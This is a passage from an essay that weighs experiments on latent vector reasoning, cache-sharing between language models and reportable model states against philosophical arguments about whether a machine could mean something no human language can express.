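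They also trained real networks on ProsQA puzzles that needed three or four steps. A two-layer network that reasoned in vectors was almost always right. The same network reasoning in words was right about 75 per cent of the time, and a 12-layer network reasoning in words was right 83 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent. In the vector network, each vector was closer to the points within reach than to the others, and closest to those the search had just reached. The training examples had shown only one correct route for each puzzle, so the network learned to follow several at once without being taught to. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) studies how training produces this behaviour in the same task.

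This is good evidence that a vector can hold a whole stage of a search, but words can express the same content. The English sentence "a traveller can reach A, B and C with at most one flight" says what **t**₁ represents. A person searching on paper could write down each airport when they first reached it, and would never need more than n names. The trained networks also gave some points more weight than others, perhaps because those points looked more promising, but a written list can include weights too. The written reasoning in the comparison followed single routes, so a fairer test of what words can do would be to train a model to write out every point within reach at each step.

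In one respect, the vector holds less than a written search. **t**₂ contains D and E but doesn't record that the traveller gets to D through B and to E through C. The model would have to work that out again from the earlier vectors or the list of flights. The vector is a more efficient way to hold a set of places, and it lets the model extend every path in one step. This may let a small network solve problems that it couldn't solve in words, without giving it any content that English can't express.

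### Exchanging internal states

Two models that work together usually send each other text. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min et al., 2025) lets them share internal states instead. For each token a model reads, its attention mechanism stores key vectors and value vectors in every layer. The keys help determine how relevant the token is to later ones, and the values carry the information it passes on to them. Together, these vectors make up the model's cache.

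In Cache-to-Cache, both models read the same question. A separate network combines their caches and adds the result to the second model's cache. The second model then answers. The researchers trained only the connecting network, on half a million examples. Some translation is necessary because two models' raw caches look quite different, even when both have read the same text.

For comparison, the first model wrote an analysis of the question, which was given to the second model. Across three pairings of small models, sharing caches raised average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests by 3.1 to 5.4 percentage points over sharing text. It was also faster, by factors of 3.5, 1.5 and 14.4 in the three pairings. The 14.4 comes from a model that ignored its instructions and wrote at great length, and the published average of 2.5 is close to the mean of the other two. Most of the delay in sharing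 text came from writing it. In one pairing, the first model took 1.3 seconds to write 80 tokens, while combining the caches took 0.09 seconds.

The gain in accuracy looks like evidence that vectors communicate something that text leaves out. But Fu and colleagues ran two further tests that suggest another explanation. In one, they trained the second model on the same examples without a partner. In the other, they paired it with a copy of itself. Averaging their scores over the four tests gives:

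| What the second model received | Average % correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.0 |
| Further training, no partner | 41.5 |
| Text from another model | 42.6 |
| Cache from a copy of itself | 46.4 |
| Cache from another model | 48.0 |

Pairing a model with a copy of itself, which had no knowledge to add, still produced about three quarters of the improvement over further training alone. The remaining 1.5 points or so depended on having a different partner. Most of the advantage over text therefore seems to come from the extra processing in the connecting network, which had hundreds of millions of parameters, rather than from a richer message. The models that exchanged text had no comparable training in writing or reading each other's notes. They were also very small, and small models may write poor notes. When two of them swapped roles, the text lowered the reader's score on a general knowledge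 test from 38.4 to 32.1 per cent, while the cache raised it to 43.5 per cent.

Fu and colleagues also report that sharing caches increased the "effective rank" of the stored vectors, roughly the number of dimensions over which they spread. It rose from 388 to 395 for keys and from 532 to 560 for values. They interpret the increase as richer semantic information. However, adding random noise to every number would also raise the effective rank, so the increase shows that the vectors vary more but not that the added variety is meaningful.

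The paper's best illustration of what text loses is a model that writes code and tells a second model where to insert some content. The instruction is ambiguous, and the second model puts the content in the wrong place. The first model's cache could convey exactly where it should go, but so could a clearer sentence. Sharing the cache does, however, spare the first model from having to decide in advance which details the second will need.

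A different experiment in the paper does show that vectors can carry more than the words they belong to. A model scored 58.4 per cent on a set of questions without examples and 63.4 per cent when worked examples came before each question. The researchers then let the model read the examples but deleted their vectors from the cache before it answered, keeping only the vectors for the question. It still scored 62.3 per cent. The question's vectors had taken in useful information from the examples, although its words were the same. This information came from text, so there is no reason to think that text couldn't express it.

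### What a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues looked more directly at which internal states a model can report. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated which small changes to the model's vectors would make it more likely to produce that token, immediately or later. They averaged the results over a thousand passages to find changes that have this effect in general, not just in one context. This gave a direction for each token in each layer. A few of these directions can capture part of the model's activity, and they call this part the J-space, after the Jacobian, the table of derivatives that the method uses.

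Typically, about 25 of the directions are active at once in the middle layers. Choosing 25 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 332 bits, a tiny fraction of the 65,536 bits that a large vector could hold. A list of 25 words would name all the active directions, but not how strongly each one was active.

These directions affect what the model does. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model activates the direction for "spider" without printing the word. When the researchers replaced it with the direction for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. The directions are also involved in what the model reports. The researchers divided the vectors for various concepts into parts inside and outside the J-space. They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and replaced one part of that concept's vector with the corresponding part of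 another concept's vector. Swapping the inside part brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the outside part.

Yet the J-space accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variance in the model's vectors, and for only 6 or 7 per cent of the typical concept's vector. This doesn't show that the model can't put the other 90 per cent of its content into words, because variance measures the spread of the numbers, not how much content they carry. One number might swing between −100 and 100 depending on whether the last token was a comma, while another moves between −1 and 1 depending on whether a tumour is malignant. If both outcomes are equally common in each case, the first number has 10,000 times the variance of the second.

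Much of what lies outside the J-space is also easy to describe. Gurnee and colleagues report that the features there mostly concern syntax and bookkeeping. For example, the model can continue a passage and break its lines at about the right length, so it must keep track of the number of characters, yet no numbers appear in the J-space as it writes. If someone asks how long a line is, numbers appear there and the model answers. In one case it correctly answered "46". The model was already using this information, but in a form it wasn't ready to report. The model could therefore tell us more, if we asked, than appears in the J-space at a given moment.

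Words can also serve some of the J-space's functions. Suppressing the most active directions left the model able to classify text and answer simple factual questions, but made it much worse at problems that required several unwritten steps. With the directions still suppressed, it did far better at mathematics when it wrote out each step, probably because the written steps held intermediate results that it would otherwise have had to keep in its vectors.

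The method may miss some of a model's content. It can find only concepts that correspond to single tokens, so "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words. It lists concepts without the relations between them, so "dog", "man" and "bite" could belong to a thought about either one biting the other. In some places, the most active words make no sense to the researchers, who don't know whether this is noise, a concept with no single-token name, or real content they failed to recognise. So we have no good estimate of what share of a model's content the method can put into words. An estimate would require a way to count the contents of the model's vectors, which neither bits nor variance provides.

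People also represent things they can't easily put into words. You can recognise a face at once but find it hard to describe it well enough for a stranger to pick it out of a crowd. Much of human reasoning may not use words either. Hao and colleagues cite brain-imaging studies in which the areas responsible for language were largely inactive during various reasoning tasks. So if a system represents more than it can readily say, that doesn't show that its content goes beyond ours. In terms of containment, a model's vectors may be richer than the model's text without being richer than human thought, or even than everything English could express.

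The gap may be even wider in people. Gurnee and colleagues point out that we can be consciously aware of images, spatial layouts and intended movements, whereas the contents they found in Claude were organised around words. They suggest this could be because a language model can act only by producing tokens. The finding is partly a product of their method, since they searched only for directions linked to words, and they accept that their account may be incomplete. Researchers could test the explanation by checking whether a language model that can also generate images develops a visual component among the contents it can report and reason with.

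## Whether a machine could mean what no human can express

The concepts that researchers have found in machines so far, such as AlphaZero's in chess, are ones that people could probably learn, name or define. A stronger claim is that a machine could mean something that no human could ever think or say. Since people can add words to their languages, the machine's meanings would have to be ones that we couldn't express even with new words.

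### Three grades of alienness

Cappelen and Dever suggest several ways in which a machine's contents might be alien, and Eklund sorts them into three grades.

In the mildest case, the machine has odd predicates, like "grue" but perhaps far more contrived. Eklund thinks languages with such predicates are plainly possible. We might be unable to learn some of them in practice, but they would play the same role in a sentence as "malignant". A language can also seem stranger than it is. In *The metaphysics of talking to aliens*, Eklund gives the example of a language invented by Jorge Luis Borges, in which "The moon rose above the river" becomes something like "upward behind the onstreaming it mooned". This language relies heavily on verbs, which our own languages already have.

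At the next grade, the language has expressions of an unfamiliar logical category. Eklund (2024), in *Three Kinds of Alienness*, explains this by comparing propositional logic with predicate logic. Propositional logic has letters for whole sentences, plus "and", "or" and "not". Predicate logic adds names, predicates and quantifiers. Someone who knew only propositional logic could use *p* for "Anna is ill" and *q* for "Everyone is ill", but the form of the letters wouldn't show that *q* implies *p*. More letters wouldn't help, because the language lacks the necessary kinds of expression. Eklund calls a language alien if it relates to every familiar language as predicate logic relates to propositional logic. It is thoroughly alien if its unfamiliar kinds of expression replace ours instead of adding to them.

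A language that keeps everything in ours and adds a new category can express all that we can, and perhaps more. A thoroughly alien language might have nothing that corresponds to "The tumour is malignant", in which case neither language would be richer than the other. Eklund also allows that humans might learn a language that is alien in his sense.

At the most extreme grade, the language describes the world without having truth conditions. "Ouch" has no truth conditions either, but it doesn't describe anything. Cappelen and Dever suggest that GPT-3's outputs, if they mean anything, might express constraints on probabilities. A printout might mean something like "treat a tumour as at least three times as likely as an infection", which could be good or bad guidance without being true or false. Eklund suggests looking for alternatives to truth. Some philosophers have explained meaning through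 provability, which can differ from truth. There might be languages in which provability, or something we have never thought of, plays the role that truth plays in ours.

Eklund also retells a story by the linguist Andrew Carstairs-McCarthy. An Earthling explains to a Martian that noun phrases refer to things, and that we combine them with verb phrases to form sentences, which are true or false. The Martian assumes that we then combine sentences with a fourth kind of unit to form a fifth, which relates to the world in a third way, beyond reference and truth, and so on. Combining our sentences only gives us longer sentences, but it isn't obvious why every language has to stop at sentences.

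One of Cappelen and Dever's examples might involve both of the more extreme grades. They imagine an AI system that makes maps and is free to redesign its methods. It adopts projections that seem less and less natural to us, switches to a non-Euclidean geometry, merges spatial, temporal and political relations, and uses symbols whose meanings depend on one another. Eventually we might not recognise the results as maps.

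We would find such maps very hard to read, but they wouldn't necessarily express anything we can't. *Alien Structure*, Mahant's (2025) review of Eklund's book of the same name, reports the book's argument that maps may express the same kinds of propositions as English sentences, however different they look.

### Whether an unfamiliar form hides a familiar meaning

A language can look alien and may still express ordinary meanings. Peter Sullivan, developing an idea of Frank Ramsey's, considers a language whose expressions all belong to one type and combine directly with each other. He says that we can't make sense of "Socrates Plato", and that if expressions of one type could combine this way, they would belong to thought with a very different logical structure. Eklund replies that we can easily give "Socrates Plato" a meaning by adopting a convention that two names side by side mean that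 their bearers stand in a certain relation, such as identity. The sentence then means that Socrates is Plato, which is false but ordinary. Similarly, "mortal senile wise" could mean that something is mortal, senile and wise.

Agustín Rayo's example is harder to explain away. In the language he describes, sentences are strings of "names" that all belong to one category, and each string corresponds to a set of possible worlds. Each name helps determine the set, much as a coordinate helps fix a point on a map, but it doesn't refer to or describe anything.

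We can build a small version of such a language from the eight possible cases in which a growth is or isn't malignant, large and painful. Number the cases from 1 to 8, with the four malignant ones first. A sentence is a string of eight symbols, each either k or m, and a k in a given place means that the sentence is true in that case. The string

kkkkmmmm

is then true in exactly the cases where the growth is malignant, although no part of it refers to a growth or means "malignant".

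There are 256 such strings, one for each content that we can express with the three descriptive words plus "and", "or" and "not". If contents are sets of cases, the two languages have the same contents despite their different structures. An alien structure could make a language richer only if we distinguish contents more finely than sets of cases do, or if the language could pick out sets of worlds that ours can't.

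Eklund asks two questions about any such invention. Is it a system of representations at all? Anyone can pair strings with sets of worlds on paper, but that may not be enough to make the strings about anything. And if it does represent, is it alien beneath the surface? He describes three ways of answering:

- Superficialists hold that a match with sets of worlds is enough for representation, and that an unfamiliar surface is enough for alienness. Rayo's language passes both tests.
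- A metaphysics-first approach starts from what propositions are. If every simple proposition consists of objects and a property or relation, a language represents something only if we can assign such propositions to its sentences, and no language can be alien.
- A cognition-first approach asks how a thinker would use the language. If speakers who say "ab" think that a stands in some relation to b, the language is alien only on the surface. If their thoughts also have the form "ab", the difference is real.

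If superficialism is true, alien languages are too easy to create to matter for this question, since rewriting a medical textbook in the letters k and m would produce one. The metaphysics-first approach rules out alien languages only if we already accept a restrictive account of propositions. The cognition-first approach is more useful for machines, because researchers can investigate how a machine processes a sentence.

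Eklund isn't sure how attractive he finds the cognition-first approach, but he illustrates it with a language that has a separate, unstructured sentence for every set of possible worlds. Even if the speakers had greater minds than ours, something would have to make each sentence represent one set rather than another. Just 20 yes-or-no features give about a million cases (2²⁰), and so roughly 2 to the power of a million sets of cases. No speaker could learn that many meanings one at a time, and neither could a machine, however much it was trained.

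A machine's sentences might also be alien even if they look exactly like English. Eklund discusses Gabe Dupre's view that people learn languages partly through innate structures specific to language, whereas neural networks use general learning methods to reproduce the data. If so, a chatbot's sentence might have a different structure from the same sentence spoken by a person. Eklund stresses that this is speculative, since a general learner could still acquire the structure of English. He adds that if such a system developed its own language, we would have no reason to assume it was structured like ours.

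No example is likely to convince someone who doubts that there are alien languages. If someone presents "αβγ" as an alien sentence and explains it in English, the doubter can say it is just a familiar sentence written in different symbols. If nobody can explain it in English, the doubter can ask whether it means anything. Eklund thinks this dilemma makes it hard to argue from examples but is only weak evidence against alien languages. His own reason for believing in them is "why not?", and Mahant quotes his remark that it would be a miracle if all possible languages were among the familiar ones.

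This is a fair challenge to the assumption that our categories are the only ones, but it doesn't show that other categories would let a speaker say more. Programming languages also differ greatly in structure, yet nearly all can compute the same functions.

### Davidson on untranslatable languages

If a machine could express contents that no human could, we would be unable to translate at least part of its language. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued that we can't make sense of radically untranslatable languages. He was arguing against the idea that people could have different conceptual schemes, or systems of categories for organising experience. He identified a scheme with a set of languages that translate into one another, so two speakers have different schemes only if translation between their languages fails. He noted that people who claim to have found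 such differences describe them in their own language. For example, Benjamin Lee Whorf held that Hopi and English can't be "calibrated", but he used English to say what Hopi sentences mean.

Davidson's case against a completely untranslatable language goes roughly like this:

1. To speak a language, someone must have many finely distinguished beliefs and intentions.
2. We can't intelligibly attribute such beliefs and intentions to a speaker unless we can translate her words.
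3. A defender might say that her language could still fit the facts. But to fit the facts is to be true, and we understand truth in another language only through translation, as in "'Es regnet' is true if and only if it is raining".
4. So we have no grasp of a language that is largely true but untranslatable.

He thinks that if only part of a language resists translation, we can interpret the rest only by assuming a great deal of agreement. We then can't tell whether the remaining difference is in concepts or in beliefs.

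A chain of translators is a possible way round this. Suppose we can translate Saturnian, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we can't. Davidson asks how we would know that a Saturnian was translating. If she told us so, we would have to wonder whether we had understood her. But we might have other evidence. If Saturnians regularly found buried objects after receiving Plutonian messages, and never found them otherwise, the messages would have to carry information about where the objects were. Davidson could answer that this doesn't make the messages a language, since tree rings carry information too.

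Cappelen and Dever offer two replies. The first is that we might recognise that a creature was sorting things into categories and find that none of them matched ours. The second is that the methods of translation might not apply to an AI system, because they work by attributing beliefs, desires or knowledge, and the system might have contents without having any of these. Davidson could answer the first by saying that we can learn an unfamiliar category, and the second by saying that a system without beliefs doesn't have a language. The second reply therefore needs another source of content, such as causal links or selection by training. If one of those is enough, a machine can have content whether or not anyone could interpret it.

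Davidson's argument also seems to prove too much. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel imagines people who permanently have the understanding of nine-year-olds, and so can't grasp Maxwell's equations or Gödel's theorem. If nobody else existed, one of them might still wonder whether there were things they could never understand, and there would be. But another of them could use Davidson's argument to tell him that the idea made no sense. Nagel thinks that more intelligent beings could understand things we never could, just as we understand things these people can't.

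Davidson mentions in passing that he will neglect asymmetries, where one language can be translated into another but not the other way round. Nagel's case is asymmetrical because we can express everything his imagined people can, but they can't express everything we can. A machine with a richer language than ours would stand in the same relation to us as we do to them.

### Whether human language is already universal

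Someone could reply to Nagel that we, unlike his imagined people, have passed a threshold beyond which nothing is out of reach. The philosopher Jerrold Katz claimed in the 1970s that every natural language has a sentence for every thought. This fits our experience of translation, since a language that lacks a word can usually borrow or define one. But this evidence comes only from thoughts humans have had, so it can't show whether there are thoughts we can't express.

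The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can understand anything that can be explained, and that a superior machine could differ from us only in speed and storage. His reason is that a universal computer can run any program if it has enough time and memory, and people can also carry out any computation if they use paper or computers to supplement their memories. The weak step in this argument is from computing to understanding. The man in the Chinese Room could work through the superior machine's program by hand without grasping what any of its states were about, and he might lack the machine's contents even if the room as a whole had them.

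Deutsch's distinction between limits in principle and limits of time and memory still matters. Suppose we could define one of a machine's categories in English, but only with ten billion clauses. At one clause a second, a person would need about 317 years to read the definition. English could express this content in principle, but no human could take it in. *How to Speak an Alien Language* (Richardson 2026) treats similar cases as limits of performance. On Richardson's view, we can understand a language if we understand its basic types of expression, even if some of its sentences are too long for us. The machine's advantage could be very useful, but it would be an advantage in memory and speed.

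Some limits on English are limits in principle. Every English sentence is a finite string of letters and other marks, so we could put all possible sentences in a single numbered list, with the shortest first. Georg Cantor proved that no numbered list can include all the real numbers, so there must be exact lengths that no English description picks out by itself. But a digital machine's outputs are finite strings too, so the same proof applies to them, and it doesn't show that a machine's language could express anything English can't.

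Hofweber (2018), in *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality*, asks whether some truths are beyond what creatures like us can think or say. If there are any, we might never notice. Hofweber (2017), in *Ineffable Facts, Deep Ignorance, and the Sub-Algebra Hypothesis, Part 2*, compares us to the integers. Adding, subtracting or multiplying integers never produces a fraction, so if integers could think, they might suppose there were no other numbers. Ordinary life and science might likewise never lead us beyond the facts we can represent. This would explain why we have no sign of inexpressible facts, but it leaves us with little reason to believe in them. A machine that could represent such facts might give us a reason to, if it succeeded at something we couldn't otherwise explain.

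Hofweber has also developed an argument for the opposite conclusion. On his account, a claim about every fact sums up all the instances we could state, such as the fact that snow is white and the fact that grass is green, rather than describing a collection of things that exist independently of our language. Since we can express each instance, every fact is expressible. This would help support the view that human minds have a central place in reality, which Hofweber (2017) calls strong idealism and admits should seem even more absurd than ordinary idealism. A simpler weakness of the argument is that we can ask, without using the word "fact", whether a machine could draw distinctions that we can't, and his account of facts doesn't obviously settle that question.

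Richardson argues that human languages can represent whatever any language can, because we can make our words refer to whatever other speakers' words refer to. Suppose angels use "flurg" for something that none of our words represents. We can stipulate that "F" refers to the same thing. In his book, Eklund objected that "F" wouldn't represent the thing in the same way. For example, "Socrates is wise" displays the structure of an object with a property, but the single letter "A" doesn't, even if we give it the same meaning.

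Richardson answers that "A" could display this structure. Let the crossbar stand for Socrates, the slanting lines for wisdom, and the fact that they are joined for Socrates being wise. More generally, we need a mapping h from our expressions to the angels' that preserves how they combine:

h(a ∗ b) = h(a) ∘ h(b),

where ∗ combines expressions in our language and ∘ combines them in the angels'. Our sentences could then mirror the structure of theirs.

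Richardson thinks the remaining difference is in understanding. We understand a sentence directly if hearing it makes us entertain its content, and indirectly if we only represent the fact that it has that content. We might understand "flurg" indirectly without being able to think what the angels think. He therefore proposes that a language is alien if understanding it directly requires us to use mental resources that we don't use for familiar languages, or to use familiar resources in a fundamentally different way. One example might be a language that speakers can understand only through mental images. If he is right, a machine can't express more than we can, but it might be able to think things that we can't. Piggybacking also requires a speaker whose words already have the content, so people might have to wait until the machine can express something before they can express it too.

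### Bridging and deference

Cappelen and Dever describe two ways of dealing with alien content. One is bridging, which means finding contents of our own that correspond to the machine's. The other is integration, which means making the machine's contents our own.

Simple ways to connect a machine's meanings with ours rely on similarity or overlap. Two people may think of Aristotle differently but still understand each other when they use his name, because their thoughts are similar enough. With overlap, a machine's content might include one of ours and add something to it, so we could grasp at least the shared part.

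If there is no similarity or overlap, Cappelen and Dever suggest looking for contents that play the same role. David Lewis held that when Anna says "I am hungry", the content is a property, being hungry, which she ascribes to herself. Other philosophers think the content must be a proposition, such as that Anna is hungry. If two communities had these different kinds of content, neither could translate the other exactly. But they could adopt a rule of treating any property P that Anna ascribes to herself as the proposition that Anna is P. The rule works because both contents can do the same job, such as explaining why Anna goes to the kitchen. Cappelen and Dever call the result communication\*, something recognisably like communication.

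They apply the idea to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being. A machine without our concept of injury couldn't follow the law as written. But it might have a concept that depends on facts about human flourishing, and we could look for a rule that uses that concept. This would be dangerous if only one of the two concepts applied in a case nobody had checked.

Integration might work by deference. Suppose a machine's red light flashes at certain objects, and we introduce the word "gloobish" for them. With semantic deference, the machine is part of what the word means, so "gloobish" means "has the feature that the AI system picks out when its red light flashes". With metasemantic deference, the machine only determines what the word means, so if it picks out the property P, "gloobish" simply means P. If nobody had ever built the machine, nothing would have been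 gloobish on the semantic definition as written, because there would have been no red light. On the metasemantic definition, objects with P would still have been gloobish.

Semantic deference is easy but doesn't give us much. We could stipulate that "iliadic" means whatever the opening words of the *Iliad* mean in Greek, but someone who knew no Greek still wouldn't know what those words mean. Metasemantic deference would bring the content itself into our language, but it is harder. Deferring to someone may require respecting their knowledge, and a machine may not know anything. The mechanism that lets people borrow content from one another may also not work between people and machines.

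Whether we could acquire the content of the machine's words in other ways depends on what gives them that content. If the content comes from causal interactions among users of the language, we might acquire it by interacting with the machine for a while. If it comes from conventions of truthfulness and trust, we might not be able to, because the machine may be unable to take part in such conventions.

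Deference also works best for the least alien concepts. "Gloobish" can go wherever "malignant" can in a sentence, but a word from an unfamiliar logical category does not fit into an English sentence, so we would first have to learn how to combine it with other expressions.

### The talking pet rock

If a machine's contents and the facts that determine them can both be alien, what stops us from finding meaning anywhere? Cappelen and Dever imagine that Alex claims a pet rock is saying that it's snowing. Beth objects that the rock has no beliefs or intentions and isn't part of any convention or causal chain of speakers. Alex agrees, but replies that these are human ways of having content, and that for a rock, having a cluster of quartz crystals on the upper left is enough.

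Cappelen and Dever answer that anyone who proposes an alien metasemantics has to explain why the features it cites would produce content. They compare this to asking what a recession would be for creatures without banks or jobs. A recession is a slowdown in economic growth, so if the creatures lived by barter, a change in how they bartered could be a recession, but all of them needing haircuts couldn't. Similarly, if content consists of truth conditions, whatever determines it has to be able to separate situations in which a sentence is true from those in which it is false. Crystals that stay in the same place whatever the weather could not meet this standard, but a machine that responds differently to different situations could.

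This answer depends on knowing what kind of thing the content is, and we don't know that in the most alien cases. For such cases, Cappelen and Dever look at what contents are for. They imagine an AI system that guides the global economy and whose outputs have as their contents probability distributions over strategies for certain games. The games the system plays and the stock market's reactions to its outputs connect the outputs with these distributions. Cappelen and Dever suggest that contents are for assessing how rationally a system acts and changes its internal states. The economic system doesn't act or form beliefs as people do, but we can assess how well it guides the economy, and the proposed contents are supposed to make the best sense of that assessment. But we can also assess how well a boiler heats a house without attributing any contents to it. The contents would have to explain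 something about the economic system that its circuits and results don't.

Cappelen and Dever use the term "meta-metasemantics" for an account of why certain facts determine meaning. If a machine is too different from us at this level, they suggest moving up to another, and they see no limit in principle to how many levels up we might have to go.

Eklund objects that the meaning of a single word would then depend on an endless chain of further facts, and many philosophers think such chains are impossible. His alternative, a single general metasemantics, doesn't start such a chain. It doesn't make the theories of particular languages true, just as the claim that all mammals breathe air doesn't make whales breathe air. One principle says that we should interpret speakers so as to maximise knowledge. Cappelen and Dever place it at a higher level, but for Eklund it may simply be a candidate for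 the general theory.

The choice between one general theory and several specific ones matters in the pet rock case, though Cappelen and Dever doubt that much more than terminology is at stake. If every level can be alien, Alex can answer each objection by moving up a level and claiming that rocks have their own standards there too. We can show that Alex is wrong only if some standard applies to every possible speaker. That standard would also limit how alien a machine's contents could be, since the machine's states would have to meet the same general conditions as ours to have any content.
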